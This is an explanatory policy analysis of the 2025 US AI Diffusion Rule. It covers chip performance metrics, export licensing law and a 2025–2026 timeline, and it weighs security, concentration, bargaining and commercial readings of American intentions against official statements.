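# What the US AI Diffusion Rule Reveals About American Intentions to Share Advanced AI

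## Background: AI chips, model weights and American export controls

The AI Diffusion Rule, formally titled the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", was a US export regulation that set the terms on which the rest of the world could buy advanced AI chips and hold the most advanced AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration.

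The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 other destinations formed the first tier and had nearly free access to chips. The second tier included most countries, and the rule capped how many chips they could import. The third tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, which could in effect buy none. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and repealed most of it in November 2026.

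The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) wrote in the official abstract that the changes would "cultivate secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI". Because the rule pursued this through license requirements and quotas, how widely the US government meant to share advanced AI is open to argument. That argument depends on facts about chips and export law.

### Chips, training and inference

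An advanced AI chip performs a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, originally designed for computer graphics and gaming. GPUs suit AI because the work consists mainly of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, and a GPU can split that work among many small cores (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). The American company Nvidia dominates the market. Its H100, released in 2022 with 80 billion transistors, has become a common unit for measuring computing power.

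Regulators need a number that separates the chips they control from the chips they leave alone. The main one is total processing performance (TPP). The definition, which Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) reproduces, is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS counts trillions of "multiply-accumulate" steps per second, in each of which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. With 8-bit numbers it works twice as fast and the TPP comes out the same, which means that a manufacturer cannot slip under a limit by quoting speeds for shorter numbers. Dividing any amount of TPP by 15,800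 turns it into a number of H100 equivalents.

Developers need these chips for two jobs. The first is training, in which a developer runs large amounts of text or other data through a model and gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. The AI Diffusion Rule controlled certain models whose training took 10^26 operations or more, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A single H100 running at its full theoretical speed would take about 3,200 years to perform that many operations. Twenty thousand H100s would take about two months at that speed, and longer in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. Developers therefore train leading models on large clusters of chips joined by fast networks.

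AI developers have needed more chips even as chips have improved. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data center GPUs at 16-bit work doubled about every 1.4 years, but they cite estimates that the computing large AI models require doubles every six to ten months. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a figure that the computing used for frontier training grew 350-million-fold over 13 years. Developers have covered much of the gap between chip speed and computing demand by buying more chips and running them for longer.

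The second job is inference, which means running the finished model to get answers. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training takes, but a popular service produces answers day and night for millions of people. Large models are also too big for the memory of a single chip. A model with a trillion internal numbers, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80, so one copy of the model needs at least 13 chips, and a busy provider runs many copies. A country with few chips will therefore struggle both to train a leading model and to serve one to its population from within its borders.

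People in a country without advanced chips may still be able to use an advanced AI model, because the chips do not have to be where the users are. Someone in Nairobi can send a question to a model running in Virginia and get a reply within seconds. A government can therefore let people abroad use AI freely while restricting chip exports, so evidence about its policy on one is not enough to establish its policy on the other.

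### Model weights

A model's weights are the internal numbers that training produces. BIS used the broader word "parameters" and, as Mayer Brown notes, defined it as "any value learned during training". Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without asking the developer, train it further for a new purpose, and remove the developer's safeguards. A customer who only sends questions over the internet can do much less, and the developer can cut off their access.

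Weights are also much harder to police than chips, because anyone with access can copy the file without shipping anything through customs. In its *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security warned cloud companies, which rent out computing power, that helping a customer based outside the first tier to train a controlled model carried a "substantial risk" that the weights would leave the country.

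Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights private and sell access to the model, while developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. The rule covered only closed-weight models, which Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes as models "with weights that are not published". A company therefore needed no license to publish its weights.

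### How export licensing works

The legal basis for American export controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), the act restored the president's statutory authority to control exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, for reasons of national security and foreign policy. The service adds that for nearly 25 years before that, presidents had kept the system going under a law on international economic emergencies. The act left the system largely unchanged but gave it a permanent legal basis.

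The act covers exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers from one holder to another inside a foreign country. Based on the wording of the statute, the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* concludes that it applies to foreigners as well as Americans. A chip that an American company sells to a data center in Dubai remains under US export law if the data center resells it.

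BIS implements the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which include the Commerce Control List. Each item on the list has a code. Advanced chips fall under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090, and the AI Diffusion Rule created 4E091 for model weights. BIS also chairs the interagency process with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy.

The AI Diffusion Rule was an "interim final rule", which BIS often uses for urgent matters. Such a rule has legal force at once, and BIS takes public comments afterwards. Congress supplied the authority but did not vote on the country lists or the quotas, so these are evidence of what one administration wanted, and the next could drop them without a new law.

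Whether a sale needs an export license depends on the item's classification code, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. If it needs one, the exporter checks for a license exception, a standing permission for any sale that meets certain conditions. The AI Diffusion Rule included an exception that let companies send advanced chips to private firms abroad for development, manufacture or storage, as long as the final customers were outside Macau and countries under an arms embargo. If no exception applies, the exporter applies for a license. Licenses generally last four years, but the rule cut this to one year for the most advanced chips.

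The policy depends mostly on the standard officials use to judge license applications. Officials grant a license under a presumption of approval, and refuse it under a presumption of denial, unless they find a special reason to do otherwise. Case-by-case review lies between the two. The Bureau of Industry and Security can therefore change its policy toward a country by changing the standard while keeping the license requirement. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did this for China and Macau, moving Nvidia's H200 (a successor to the H100) and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

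A license requirement alone is therefore weak evidence of how much a government means to share. The AI Diffusion Rule required a license for advanced chips bound for any country, including Britain and Japan, but a license exception lifted the requirement for most sales to the first tier.

The regulations also sort countries into lettered groups, so that a rule can refer to "D:5" without naming each member. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela. Groups D:1 and D:4 cover countries that raise other security concerns, and several Gulf states are in D:4. Groups A:5 and A:6 contain closer partners. Under the headquarters test, BIS considers where the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered as well as the buyer's location, so a Chinese cloud company's data center in Malaysia counts as Chinese.

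### The foreign direct product rule

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the advanced ones, mostly in Taiwan. A chip shipped from a Taiwanese factory to a buyer in Singapore may never enter the United States. US export controls still apply to it under the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain foreign-made goods produced with American technology.

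The test for advanced chips has two parts. First, the chip must be on the list of controlled chips, and it must also either be the direct product of specified American software or technology or come from a plant in which a major piece of equipment is itself such a product. The leading chip factories all depend on American design software and machinery, so their advanced chips meet this condition. Second, the seller must know that the chip is going to a destination the rule covers. Before 2025, the rule covered listed groups of countries, as well as companies headquartered in those under arms embargoes. The AI Diffusion Rule extended this to any location worldwide.

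BIS applied similar reasoning to model weights. The rule treated a foreign data center full of controlled chips as the "plant" and the weights trained there as its product. A French company that trained a sufficiently large closed-weight model on Nvidia chips in France would have needed a US license or a license exception to send the weights abroad.

This doctrine lets the US government decide who receives chips that it neither makes nor owns. A lack of legal reach therefore explains little of how the AI Diffusion Rule allocated chips, which makes the choice of countries and quantities better evidence of what officials wanted.

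### From China in 2022 to more destinations in 2023

The controls began with China on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips, computers containing them and certain equipment for making semiconductors. According to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the purpose was to hold back China's military modernization and surveillance, and Chinese authorities sought advanced chips to develop AI models that would further their goal of surpassing the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

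Chinese companies can get around a ban on chip sales to China by obtaining chips through a buyer in another country or by setting up a subsidiary abroad. Ansari points out that chip controls assume authorities can check who uses a chip after its sale and detect its diversion through third countries, but that the controls themselves provide neither ability. A government without these abilities can try to restrict initial sales to more countries, as BIS did in October 2023.

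The new rules, in force from 17 November 2023, extended the license requirement for advanced chips to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6, and introduced the headquarters test for chips. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg also lists new warning signs to help chip factories recognize restricted designs, and a duty to notify BIS before exporting some chips just below the threshold. BIS reviewed license applications for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries with a presumption of denial. Applications for the other destinations had a presumption of approval, unless the buyer's headquarters or parent company was in Macau or an embargoed country.

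In October 2024 BIS began letting data center owners apply to become "validated end users." Once approved, an owner could receive chips without a separate license for each shipment.

Before the AI Diffusion Rule, at the end of 2024, a Polish company could buy any number of H100s without a license, and a Saudi company needed a license that officials were inclined to grant. Neither country had a quota. The rule placed both in its second tier, which was subject to quotas. BIS gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply, to allow time for study and comment, and by then a new administration was in office. BIS never enforced the quotas, so their effect on the world's supply of chips can only be estimated.

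### Timeline, January 2025 to November 2026

- 13 January 2025: BIS announces the AI Diffusion Rule, which takes legal effect the same day. The government's official journal, the Federal Register, publishes it on 15 January.
- 13 May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the rule and plans to repeal and replace it, as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported.
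- 19 November 2025: Senator Elizabeth Warren asks the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, to determine whether the May press release legally counts as a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury.
- 12 May 2026: GAO issues its determination. No replacement rule had appeared by early June, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted.
- 31 May 2026: BIS issues guidance confirming that the headquarters test of November 2023 still applies to advanced chips.
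- 19 November 2026: BIS publishes an interim final rule that removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule and keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out.

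## How an intention can be inferred from a rule, and four readings of this one

Governments rarely publish a full account of what they want, and what they do publish may be tactical. Analysts can instead infer a government's aims from what it does or binds itself to do. An aim inferred this way is the government's revealed intent, as distinct from the aim it announces.

### Revealed preference

The idea comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that a theory of consumers should start from what people buy, without assumptions about what goes on in their heads. Suppose a shopper buys basket x when the same money would also have covered basket y (p · y ≤ p · x, where p is the list of prices). The shopper has then revealed a preference for x over y. Samuelson added the condition that the same shopper should never choose y when x is also affordable, since otherwise there is no stable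 ranking to discover.

The same reasoning works for a government as long as we can name the options it turned down. American officials could have left Poland's access to H100s unlimited. They chose a quota, so they preferred it to unlimited access, given what they believed at the time. The choice doesn't show why they preferred it, because fear of smuggling, a wish to keep large training runs elsewhere and a wish to have something to trade could all have led to the same quota.

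Comparing cases narrows the possible reasons. If officials cared only about smuggling, two countries with the same smuggling risk should get the same treatment. BIS put Spain in the first tier and Portugal in the second, so officials either saw a difference in smuggling risk or also considered something else.

Single clauses can help in the same way. One barred an approved American cloud company from placing more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one second-tier country. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, argue that this limit would have done little for national security, given the other conditions such a company had to meet. If they are right, a different aim or excess caution might explain the limit.

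### Cheap talk and costly signals

Scholars of international relations study a similar problem, which is how one state can work out what another will do. They call a statement cheap talk if the speaker could make it just as easily whether it was true or false. The phrase "responsible diffusion" in the official abstract comes close to cheap talk, because an administration could have written it whether it meant to share a great deal or very little.

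A costly signal is harder to fake. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders sink costs when they do something expensive in advance, such as mobilizing troops. They tie their hands when they make a commitment in front of a domestic audience that will punish them for abandoning it. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind, but real cases do not always follow this logic, which he treats as a puzzle.

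In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon tested the theory in a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament. Both kinds of signal affected how resolved the politicians judged a leader to be, but how credible they found the signals depended on their own views of foreign policy. Two foreign governments could therefore draw different conclusions from the same American rule about what Washington wanted.

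Cheap talk still carries some information. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, points out that making a threat can be dangerous because it changes how other states see the government that makes it. A government that threatens anyway shows that it cares about the issue.

The AI Diffusion Rule was stronger evidence of American intentions than talk, though it did not require the administration that issued it to give up very much. Domestic opponents included Nvidia and the software company Oracle, which called it "by far history's worst government technology idea". India and Israel also complained. But chip companies would have borne the lost sales, and the next administration would have had to deal with most of the diplomatic damage. A delivered shipment of chips is stronger evidence of an intention to share, since a government cannot easily take it back.

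### Objections to reading an aim into the rule

The people in a government may want different things. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued this about legislatures in 1992, writing that Congress is a "they", not an "it". Hundreds of members can vote for the same bill for different reasons, and there is no reliable way to combine those reasons into a single purpose.

Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, agrees that Congress has few collective intentions but rejects Shepsle's explanation. A corporation can intend to settle a lawsuit even if only its general counsel knows about the suit, because its members have agreed to leave legal strategy to the counsel. Congress, on his account, has no similar agreement to treat a bill's sponsors as speaking for everyone. *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* answers Shepsle differently, arguing that groups do make decisions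 and that looking for their intent means looking for the meaning of those decisions in the surrounding evidence, without imagining a collective mind.

By Doerfler's test, BIS looks more like a corporation than like Congress. It has a chain of command, and Congress and the president gave it authority over export rules, so it makes sense to ask what BIS intended. But BIS did not decide alone, because other departments take part in export control policy.

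Graham Allison compared three explanations of this kind of government decision in his work on the Cuban missile crisis, which he began publishing in 1969. In the first, the state chooses like a single rational person. In the second, its actions come from organizations following their routines. In the third, they result from bargaining among officials whose jobs give them different priorities, and the outcome may be something none of them wanted. The AI Diffusion Rule shows some signs of bargaining. In *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*, Winter-Levy (2025) describes it as full of compromises and carve-outs from a long and sometimes contentious process between agencies.

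Constraints also make intentions harder to infer, because a choice made under pressure shows less about them than a free one. The foreign direct product rule gave officials wide legal freedom, but they had less freedom in practice. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats the quotas as an admission that the government could not police every data center abroad and had to reduce the number of spare chips in circulation instead. Diplomacy also limited the options. The United States needs Japan and the Netherlands to help keep chipmaking equipment from China, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn that both could slow that cooperation if Washington cut off their chips. The two countries' place in the first tier may reflect American dependence on them as well as American willingness to share.

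A limit also reveals little if nobody was about to reach it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, so requiring approved American companies to keep at least half of their AI computing power at home would probably have changed little for many of them.

BIS issued the rule a week before the officials who wrote it left office. In Fearon's terms, they had hardly tied their hands, since no voter could punish them for failing to enforce it. A month earlier, Winter-Levy (2024) predicted in *The AI Export Dilemma* that any such late announcement would have "muted impact". Officials who will not have to live with a rule may write down what they really want, or they may ask for more than they would have enforced. Although the rule came late, it grew out of the 2023 controls and months of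 difficult negotiation over chips for G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

Samuelson's consistency condition assumes a single chooser, but one administration wrote the rule and another, with different priorities, dropped it. Choices that both administrations made, such as keeping the headquarters test, are better evidence of a lasting American aim than choices that only one made.

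### Security

Before the rule came out, Winter-Levy interviewed dozens of officials, company staff and researchers and sorted opinion on AI exports into three strategies: control, diffusion and leverage. The readings below are similar but divide control into security and concentration, because keeping chips away from China and keeping leading AI development in the United States call for different rules.

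On the security reading, the rule was meant to keep chips and model weights from China and from thieves. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reads much of the rule this way. Its *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025) endorses the rule's core security objectives, including action against chip smuggling and against adversaries who train leading models on rented computers.

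The history supports treating this as a serious motive. Winter-Levy reports that officials in 2023 worried about Chinese institutions renting chips through foreign cloud services. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia after Washington tightened controls on the Middle East and Central Asia, and they expect it to shift again with each new set of controls. Officials who care only about China therefore have a reason to restrict countries with no smuggling problem yet.

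If security was the aim, the rule's limits should depend on the risk of diversion and theft. A buyer that removes that risk should be able to get as many chips as it wants.

### Concentration

According to the concentration reading, the United States wanted leading models to be developed at home and in a few allied countries, and other countries' own ambitions were part of the problem even if no chip ever reached China. CSIS says bluntly that the objective was to keep second-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy say more mildly that the designers tried to keep the largest computing clusters and most powerful systems in the United States and close allies, while leaving most commercial activity alone.

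The best-known argument for such a policy is a June 2024 memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected AI to bring extraordinary scientific and military advances within a few years, and asked whether the United States wanted "some capricious Middle Eastern dictatorship" to control the infrastructure for them. A host government could steal model weights from a data center or seize the building. Winter-Levy compares this to Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956.

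Some people reach the same conclusion out of concern for AI safety. Competition between the United States and China already gives both countries reasons to cut corners, and each additional country at the frontier would leave less room for careful testing.

CNAS also supports part of this reading. It recommends keeping something like quotas on the UAE and Saudi Arabia because those countries could "leapfrog" the American lead, and it lists smuggling separately.

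If this reading is correct, the size of a country's computing clusters should matter even when the country is friendly and its data centers are secure.

### Bargaining

In the bargaining reading, Washington restricts access at first so that it can offer more in return for security standards or political alignment. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how BIS restricted the whole world first and then granted exemptions, which gave it leverage to make data center companies track and report their chips. Heim's *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) also describes computing power as a "strategic leverage point" for shaping how AI spreads.

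The G42 negotiations were a precedent. The company got access to Nvidia chips in exchange for divesting from Chinese firms, removing Huawei equipment and partnering with Microsoft. A month before the rule appeared, Winter-Levy judged that the Biden administration had "seemingly gravitated" toward leverage.

People who favor bargaining disagree about what to ask for. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, wants to use access to chips for safety. His proposal takes its name from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953 and has three parts:

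- Member states regulate their own leading AI developers to prevent catastrophes.
- The states that gain most from AI share the benefits, especially with poorer members. This could mean subsidized access to models, computing power reserved for running them, or cash.
- Members deny chips and dangerous models to states outside the agreement, so that nobody can undercut the other two commitments.

O'Keefe would open membership to most states willing to accept the terms. He also warns that a badly designed scheme could let a country collect chips and weights and then leave. A rule built on his plan would place duties on the United States as well as on buyers, and would include some promise of benefits. Broader bargaining would include trade concessions, military access or votes at the United Nations.

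The theory behind much of this is "weaponized interdependence", from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Global networks of finance, data and production run through a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Reporting duties for data centers resemble the first, and chip quotas resemble the second. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) discusses this theory but asks whether American controls on China are as powerful as their supporters believe.

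### Commerce

The commerce reading is that the rule served American companies and made other countries dependent on them. CSIS describes how this could happen. A data center owner in Malaysia borrows heavily to build, and loan payments come due while the owner waits for approval to import chips. An American cloud company with advance approval can install chips at once, so the owner leases the building to it. Local customers then build their software on the American service, and switching becomes expensive. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm that CSIS cites, used the phrase "Microsoft Regulatory Capture" in the title of its analysis.

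Dependence also gives the US government power later. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe access to leading models as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, regardless of alliances.

Others argue that US policy should pursue American market share, without saying that the rule did. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* calls for making American AI and computing the default in international markets. CNAS (2025) later recommended spreading useful AI applications to reduce other countries' demand for their own leading-edge computing.

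Nvidia's opposition to the rule is hard to reconcile with a simple form of this reading. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) argues that the quotas would reduce world demand for American-designed chips. A commercial motive would have to favor cloud companies over chipmakers, and only some cloud companies, because Oracle also objected.

### A compromise with no single aim

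Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy call the rule a compromise between control, leverage and the promotion of American products. This could mean that one group of officials deliberately balanced several aims. It could also mean, as in Allison's third explanation, that each agency won the clauses it cared about and nobody chose the rule as a whole.

A rule written to balance several aims should have clauses that fit together, with exceptions where two aims conflict, whereas bargaining between agencies should leave clauses that work against each other or country lists that follow no single principle. The bargaining explanation needs such specific evidence because almost any complicated rule looks like a compromise from the outside.

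### What each reading predicts

The four readings overlap, and all are compatible with strict limits on China. The table therefore leaves China out and covers cases where the readings lead to different expectations.

| Observable feature | Security | Concentration | Bargaining | Commerce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted ally with little diversion risk | No quota | A quota, unless the ally is one of a few partners in developing leading models | A quota until the ally offers something in return | No quota, or one that steers customers to American cloud companies |
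| A foreign-owned data center that meets every security standard | No further limit | A limit on size remains | A larger allowance as a reward | Worse terms than an American owner gets |
| An American cloud company's data centers abroad | Security conditions only | A ceiling on the share of its chips abroad | Terms that depend on the host government's commitments | Few limits |
| A country's route into the first tier | Better export enforcement | None, or a very narrow one | Negotiation | Openness to American companies |
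| Ordinary use of American AI over the internet | Open, with checks for hostile users | Open | Open, or limited as extra pressure | Actively promoted |
| An offer of investment or trade concessions without new safeguards | No extra chips | No extra chips | Extra chips, unless Washington bargains only over safety | Extra chips if American companies gain |

The first row depends on a judgment about risk, and analysts disagree about Poland, the most obvious case. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy count it among the countries with low smuggling and governance risks. CSIS suggests that Washington unofficially filtered out otherwise dependable allies whose export enforcement it considered too weak. If American officials honestly believed Poland's enforcement was too weak, its quota fits the security reading.

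## Official statements about sharing AI, 2024 to 2026

The United States can share AI by letting foreigners send questions to American models, selling them chips, or giving them model weights. It can also help them train their own models, pay them part of the revenue, or give them a say in how the technology develops. Some of these would give them far more power than others, but American officials often promised "access" or "benefits" without specifying which they meant.

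How well an official promise shows what a government intends depends partly on its audience. Diplomats at the United Nations want votes from developing countries, while an economic adviser addressing Americans wants to show that jobs will stay at home. Both have a reason to say what their listeners like, whatever the government intends. A statement is better evidence if it would annoy its audience, or if officials repeat it to audiences that want opposite things.

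### Promises to developing countries in 2024

In March 2024 the United States led the drafting of the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI. Mishra (2024) reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* that more than 120 other countries backed the text and that the Assembly adopted it without a vote.

The UN General Assembly draft *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) called on governments to help developing countries take part "throughout the life cycle" of AI systems, which it defined to include design and development as well as use and sale. It sought to enable these countries to "harness data and compute resources" and supported their "effective, equitable and meaningful participation" in international talks on governing AI. Read literally, this goes well beyond letting people use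 AI, because it covers hardware, the ability to build models and a say in decisions.

The commitments were loose, however. The sponsors wrote that technology transfer should happen "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves the owner of a technology free to refuse. The resolution covered only non-military AI. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so it did not require any country to supply chips. The sponsors included Israel, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, all of which BIS put in the second tier ten months later.

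In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, sponsored by China and supported by the United States, that urged wealthy countries to close the gap in AI with poorer ones, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. At the time, the United States was refusing to license advanced chips for China. It supported the resolution without changing that policy, which suggests that such votes commit it to very little.

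In *Secretary Antony J. Blinken at the Advancing Sustainable Development*, Secretary of State Blinken (2024) made similar promises that September at an event alongside the UN's annual meetings. He said inclusive AI means that more people can "access, understand, and develop AI" to solve their own problems. He also wanted governments, companies and civil society to "all have a voice in shaping the governance and applications" of the technology.

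Blinken added that this was "not an act of generosity" and served American companies, entrepreneurs and investors. That makes part of his promise more believable, because a government is likely to keep sharing something that earns its companies money. But that reasoning applies mainly to selling American products and much less to helping foreigners build competing ones.

At the same event Blinken launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The State Department's *United States and Eight Companies Launch the Partnership for Global Inclusivity* (2024) lists what each partner would contribute to a total of more than $100 million:

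- Amazon offered $10 million in credits for its cloud services.
- Anthropic offered government projects up to $1 million of access to its Claude models, and OpenAI offered an initial $1 million in credits along with training.
- Nvidia promised $10 million a year in training programs for developers in emerging economies.
- Meta promised more than $10 million to support the use of open-source AI, including its open-weight Llama models.
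- The State Department intended to provide $10 million to widen access, "subject to the availability of funds". It planned another $23 million with Congress, over half of it for programs using AI to advance democracy, human and labor rights, and justice.

One of the partners' three goals was "compute", by which they meant access to models, cloud credits and other tools. A credit buys time on a machine that the American company still owns. Even at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, Amazon's $10 million would rent only about 570 H100s for a year, and customers could spend the credits on other services instead.

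Microsoft said it would invest a much larger sum, more than $12 billion over two years, in data centers, internet connections and training in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America. The partnership's total evidently leaves this out. The investment would put hardware in those regions, but much of it would belong to Microsoft. Meta's program helped people with model weights that anyone could already download.

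The partnership therefore offered much less than inclusive AI as Blinken defined it. It could help a Kenyan developer adapt an existing model to a local language, but it did not offer Kenya the means to train a leading model.

### The National Security Memorandum, October 2024

A month later, President Biden set out the government's aims for AI in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The memorandum is better evidence of those aims than a speech because it required the heads of departments and intelligence agencies to carry out specific tasks by set deadlines.

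Biden's first objective was for the United States to lead the world in developing safe AI and to remain "home to the world's most sophisticated computational facilities". He also committed the government to "promote equitable access to AI's benefits" and to work with many allies and partners on international rules. These aims are compatible as long as "benefits" means the results of using AI, but they would conflict if other countries also wanted the most advanced data centers.

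In one passage, Biden did tell the government to pursue joint development and use of AI with "select allies and partners", and asked the Defense Department to study which countries might take part. The passage covered AI for national security, so it concerned a military and intelligence partnership with a few countries. The study was due within 150 days, in March 2025, after Biden had left office.

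The memorandum was much more guarded about model weights, which it classed as "critical technical artifacts", information that would substantially lower the cost of recreating, obtaining or using a model. Biden warned that foreign actors might try to get it through "technology transfer and data localization requirements", which make companies hand over know-how or keep data in a country as a condition of doing business there.

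Seven months earlier, the United States had supported technology transfer at the UN. The two positions can be reconciled because the UN text covered only transfers that both sides agreed to. American officials were willing to let companies share technology voluntarily, but did not accept that other countries could demand it.

On the same day, *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum* (Brainard, 2024) explained the policy to an American audience. Brainard called keeping the lead in the most advanced models "vital for our national security". She also recalled technologies that Americans had developed but that moved abroad for lack of government support, and described the jobs that data centers would create for pipefitters and electricians. Her worry about losing an industry would apply whether it moved to a friendly country or a hostile one. Domestic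 politics gave her a reason to stress this worry, but the memorandum gave agencies the same aim of keeping the best facilities in the United States.

### What officials said about the AI Diffusion Rule

When the administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned that the United States must not "offshore this critical technology" and called for AI everywhere to run "on American rails". These phrases, about where AI is built and whose technology people use, together describe a world in which AI spreads widely but other countries depend on the United States for it.

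The White House said openly that trusted companies from the United States and close allies could expand around the world while "keeping frontier training at home". It described chips for the second tier mainly as a way to serve foreign governments, healthcare providers and local businesses. Those customers need computing power to run models, but few need enough to train a leading one.

The administration also offered to let governments double their quotas if they aligned their export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States. This fits the bargaining reading, although most of Washington's conditions concerned security. Clean energy is an exception, because it does nothing to stop smuggling or theft. The White House spoke of "shared values" in these arrangements, but partners would be joining a policy that Washington had already written.

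The White House wrote in the fact sheet that the "overwhelming majority of chip orders" were for no more than about 1,700 advanced chips and would need no license. That majority is a share of orders, not chips. A single order for 100,000 chips includes more chips than 58 orders of the maximum exempt size, so most orders could go through freely even if the rule restricted most of the chips that second-tier buyers wanted.

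The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) quoted four senior officials, who emphasized different things. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said allies wanted to share in AI's benefits and promised to "broadly share the benefits with partner countries". Matthew Borman, a senior export control official, wanted trusted partners to be able to use the technology "for the benefit of civil society".

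National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan was more specific, saying the rule would ensure that "frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries" while American AI spread globally. This is the clearest official support for the concentration reading. Many Americans would have liked to hear it, but Sullivan had diplomatic reasons to leave it out because so many foreign governments were not among the close allies he described.

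Elsewhere in the same release, BIS promised that secure and responsible foreign buyers would have access to the most advanced American models and to the large clusters of chips "necessary to train those models". That sounds like an offer to share the ability to train, which is hard to reconcile with Sullivan's statement. BIS may have meant clusters that were large but much smaller than the biggest American ones, or the two passages may reflect different views inside the government. Only the limits in the legal text show how much training the rule would have allowed.

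The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave another reason on its web page *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, where it said it wanted to reduce the risks from "unchecked proliferation of the most advanced AI models and largest clusters". The added phrase "at any given time" suggests that BIS meant to keep limiting whatever was most advanced as the technology improved. BIS may have been concerned that more countries would reach the frontier, or that each additional large cluster would give thieves another place to look for valuable model weights.

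### The reasons in the preamble

Federal agencies give their reasons for a new rule in a nonbinding preamble. The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) begins with the Export Control Reform Act and quotes Congress's statement that national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. Under the law, then, American leadership is part of national security. When officials cite "national security", they may mean keeping chips from China, staying ahead of everyone, or both.

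BIS then warned, citing a February 2024 assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, that advanced AI could strengthen foreign militaries and intelligence services, support cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. Its example was a model trained on chemical or biological data that offers step-by-step help and troubleshooting to someone trying to make a weapon.

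This argument justifies controlling dangerous models, but it does not explain the whole rule. BIS exempted open-weight models, although one with the same abilities would be just as dangerous. The danger of weapons development also does not explain why one trusted ally should get fewer chips than another, unless officials thought the first was more likely to lose control of them.

BIS wrote that advanced models could do great good "in the United States and across the globe", and mentioned healthcare, education, food and climate change. But it attached the condition that the models be "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions".

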